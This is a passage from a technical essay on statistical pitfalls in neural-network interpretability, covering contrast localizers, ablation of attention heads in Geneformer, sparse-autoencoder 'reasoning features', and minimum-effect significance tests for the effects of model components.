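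The signs of the coefficient and the attribution agree more often when both are clearly different from zero. Under steering, both were significant for 141 of the FDFI-selected feature-task pairs, and their signs differed in 27 of these. A probe coefficient is therefore a poor guide to the size of an effect, but often a fair guide to its direction if the probe reads the token being edited.

Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten features per task by different rules and ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the interval for the average difference (−0.18 to 1.44) includes zero. The attribution rule has a built-in advantage because it is designed to select features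 whose effects add up in one direction, while the effects of features chosen by the other rules may cancel out. Guo and colleagues planned this comparison only after seeing their aggregate results.

Guo and colleagues give an example using the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranks first among 39 raises this probability to 0.353, while ablating the feature it ranks 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though the first edit is four times as large. They call the example post hoc. They wrote the rule for choosing it after the main analysis and required a case in which the attribution set beat the FDFI set, and only one case qualified. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, the lower-ranked feature again had the larger effect, but it changed the probability by only 0.014 and 0.007.

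### Contrast localizers

Some researchers select units with a method from brain imaging. As Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Emergent Social World Models*, neuroscientists locate the regions involved in Theory of Mind (reasoning about other people's beliefs and wishes) by comparing brain responses to two kinds of story. In one kind a character holds a false belief, and in the other a picture contains false information. The stories are otherwise similar, so regions that respond more to the false-belief stories are candidates.

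For a language model, the researcher records every unit's activation on both kinds of text, computes Welch's t for each unit and keeps a fixed share with the highest values, often 1%. Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 outputs each, so the top 1% is 1,310 units. The method returns 1,310 units even if no unit in the model responds to the difference between the texts. If 5,000 units respond, it misses at least 3,690 of them. A procedure that controls the FDR would usually return nothing in the first case and could return thousands of units in the second. A fixed share is convenient for ablations because every set has the same size, but it doesn't show how many of the selected units are false findings.

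Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested whether such units cause behaviour. They localized units for Theory of Mind and for arithmetic in 11 language models and five models that also process images, then set the top 1% to zero. On six benchmarks, this never lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random units or the 1% with the lowest t-values. On a set of maths problems, removing the units with the lowest t-values lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the top units. On all three Theory of Mind benchmarks, removing the arithmetic units lowered accuracy more than removing the Theory of Mind units.

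These results count against the particular units, but less clearly against the method. The Theory of Mind localizer used only ten stories of each kind. A test at the 0.05 level with that sample would detect a difference of half a standard deviation less than 20% of the time, so the ranking of units must be noisy. The units with the lowest t-values are also a strange control. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as least involved in the task, but a strongly negative t means that a unit was more active on the control texts, not that it responded equally to both kinds of text. Tsvilodub and colleagues generated 100 stories per condition and report what they call suggestive causal evidence for localized Theory of Mind units.

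The method has worked better for grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each phenomenon. They used half the pairs to localize units and the other half to test the effect of ablating them. Ablation lowered accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 when random units were ablated. The average drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model.

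They also repeated the localization on the second half of the pairs. Depending on the phenomenon, 63% to 95% of the units reappeared. When they assigned the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at random, the method still returned 1% of the units each time, but only about 1% of those reappeared, as expected by chance. Repeating the selection can thus show when a method that always returns a fixed share of units has selected noise. But it can't identify causes, and phenomena whose units reappeared more reliably did not have significantly larger ablation effects.

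Different kinds of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb or between "these" and a plural noun, shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other, but only 6% to 8% with phenomena that don't involve agreement. This makes it more plausible that the units respond to agreement in general rather than to the wording of one set of sentences.

A unit that responds strongly may have little influence alone. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for single neurons that respond to a concept such as Paris. Forcing the most selective neuron to stay active made the model's text worse without making it about the concept. Adding a direction computed from the whole residual stream did steer the text towards the concept. The neurons' selectivity also fell to about a third on concept examples not used to choose them.

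### Regulatory heads and reasoning features

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tests all three claims on Geneformer, a transformer that reads the activity of genes in a single cell. Biologists have used its attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov used published experiments that had silenced 280 genes one at a time, and asked whether attention predicts which other genes change in response. He scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen affected gene ranks above a randomly chosen unaffected one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

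Attention passes the first test, with an AUROC of 0.704, but fails the second. Three simple properties of each gene, including its average activity and how much that activity varies, reach an AUROC of 0.895 without any model, and adding attention to them changes the AUROC by −0.0004 (95% interval: −0.001 to 0.000).

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention recovers the regulatory pairs listed in a reference database, then removed the highest-ranked heads.

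| Heads removed | AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | |
| Top 20 | 0.703 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 | 0.10 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | below 10⁻⁸ |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But a significant drop for one group and a non-significant drop for the other don't establish that the drops differ. That requires comparing them directly. Redundant heads could also hide an effect, and Kendiukhov acknowledges having no positive control to show that the method would detect known causal regulation.

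The result may also depend on which layers the heads are in. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score that Kendiukhov reports for the attention weights of layer 13. If the ablations use the same weights, removing anything later in the network can't change the score. That would explain why removing all the heads of layer 14, or the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704. Heads that recover known regulatory pairs tend to be in late layers, whereas random heads come from all layers. Comparing the top heads with random heads from the same layers would show whether this difference in layers explains the result.

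In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined SAE features that are more active on reasoning than on ordinary text. Such a difference can be real and highly significant even if a feature responds only to words that are common in reasoning. To test for this, they inserted a few of the words associated with each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features became active.

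For the remaining features, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but did not activate it. Steering with the features hardly changed the models' benchmark scores, though Ma and colleagues describe that experiment as small. The insertions show what is enough to activate a feature, so they refute the label "reasoning feature" more directly than a causal role. A feature for words like "therefore" could still help a model reason, and the evidence against that is the limited steering results.

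### When prompts are unlimited

The 20 random heads in Kendiukhov's study lowered the AUROC by only 0.007, with a p-value below 10⁻⁸. Critics of significance tests object that such results are inevitable, because researchers can generate as many prompts as they like. Hardly any component of a trained network has an effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts researchers can reject nearly every null hypothesis.

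Correcting for multiple testing gives little protection against effects too small to matter. Suppose the mean activations of a head differ by 0.02 standard deviations between two kinds of prompt. With 98,000 prompts of each kind, the difference has an 80% chance of remaining significant after a Bonferroni correction for GPT-2 small's 144 heads. That many prompts are easy to generate, since seven IOI templates, with two orders of names, 13 places, 14 objects and 100 names, yield 25 million different prompts. The correction still works as promised, but it only guards against mistaking an effect of exactly zero for a real one.

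One reply is to test against a minimum effect. The null hypothesis is then that ablating the head lowers the logit difference by at most, say, 0.1. Suppose the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and she uses 10,000 prompts, so the standard error is 0.01. A head with an average effect of 0.05 is five standard errors from zero, but she can't reject the new null hypothesis, and more prompts won't help. She can reject it for a head with an average effect of 0.15, which is five standard errors above the minimum. For a permutation test, she subtracts 0.1 from every difference before flipping signs. She can then apply Holm's rule or the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values as usual, and a false finding is now a head whose effect is no larger than the minimum.

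She has to set the minimum before seeing the results, on a scale that means the same thing everywhere. The average effect of matched random groups is one option. A poor scale can mislead. When Wu and colleagues steered Qwen3 models with a fixed coefficient, larger models seemed easier to steer. But the length of the added vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the residual stream vector, depending on the model. Once they expressed steering strength as a share of the residual stream vector's length and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, the trend was no longer significant.

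Reporting an interval lets readers apply their own minimum effect size. In a second type of cell, with 3.8 million pairs of genes, adding attention to the simple gene properties raised Kendiukhov's AUROC by 0.0001, and both ends of the interval also round to 0.0001. The effect is significant but too small to be useful, which a p-value alone would not show. An interval is just as helpful when a result isn't significant. Wu and colleagues estimate the trend in steerability at 0.31 per doubling of model size, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73, and note that a moderate increase remains possible.

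Confidence intervals also need a correction if a researcher reports them only for selected heads, because the selected effects tend to be overestimated. Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed in 2005 that someone who selects R of m effects should use a confidence level of 1 − 0.05R/m instead of 95%. For 10 of 144 heads, that is 99.65%.

The objection also overlooks that more prompts give more evidence only about the population they come from. Suppose she generates a million prompts from the seven IOI templates, and ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.05 on average. For sentences built from these templates, the standard error is about 0.001, so the effect is clearly not zero. But if the effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error for sentences of this kind in general is 0.1/√7, or 0.038, and the p-value is about 0.23. Another million prompts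 from the same templates would barely change that standard error or p-value. She would need more templates to generalise beyond these seven, and she should say which population she sampled from.

The choice of population can also change what a coefficient measures. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the prompts of a task, about two thirds to four fifths of a typical probe coefficient came from differences between prompts with different answers or lengths, so they estimated effects within sets of prompts that had the same answer and length. Their intervals treat the prompts as independent draws, and they suggest accounting for shared templates as a next step.
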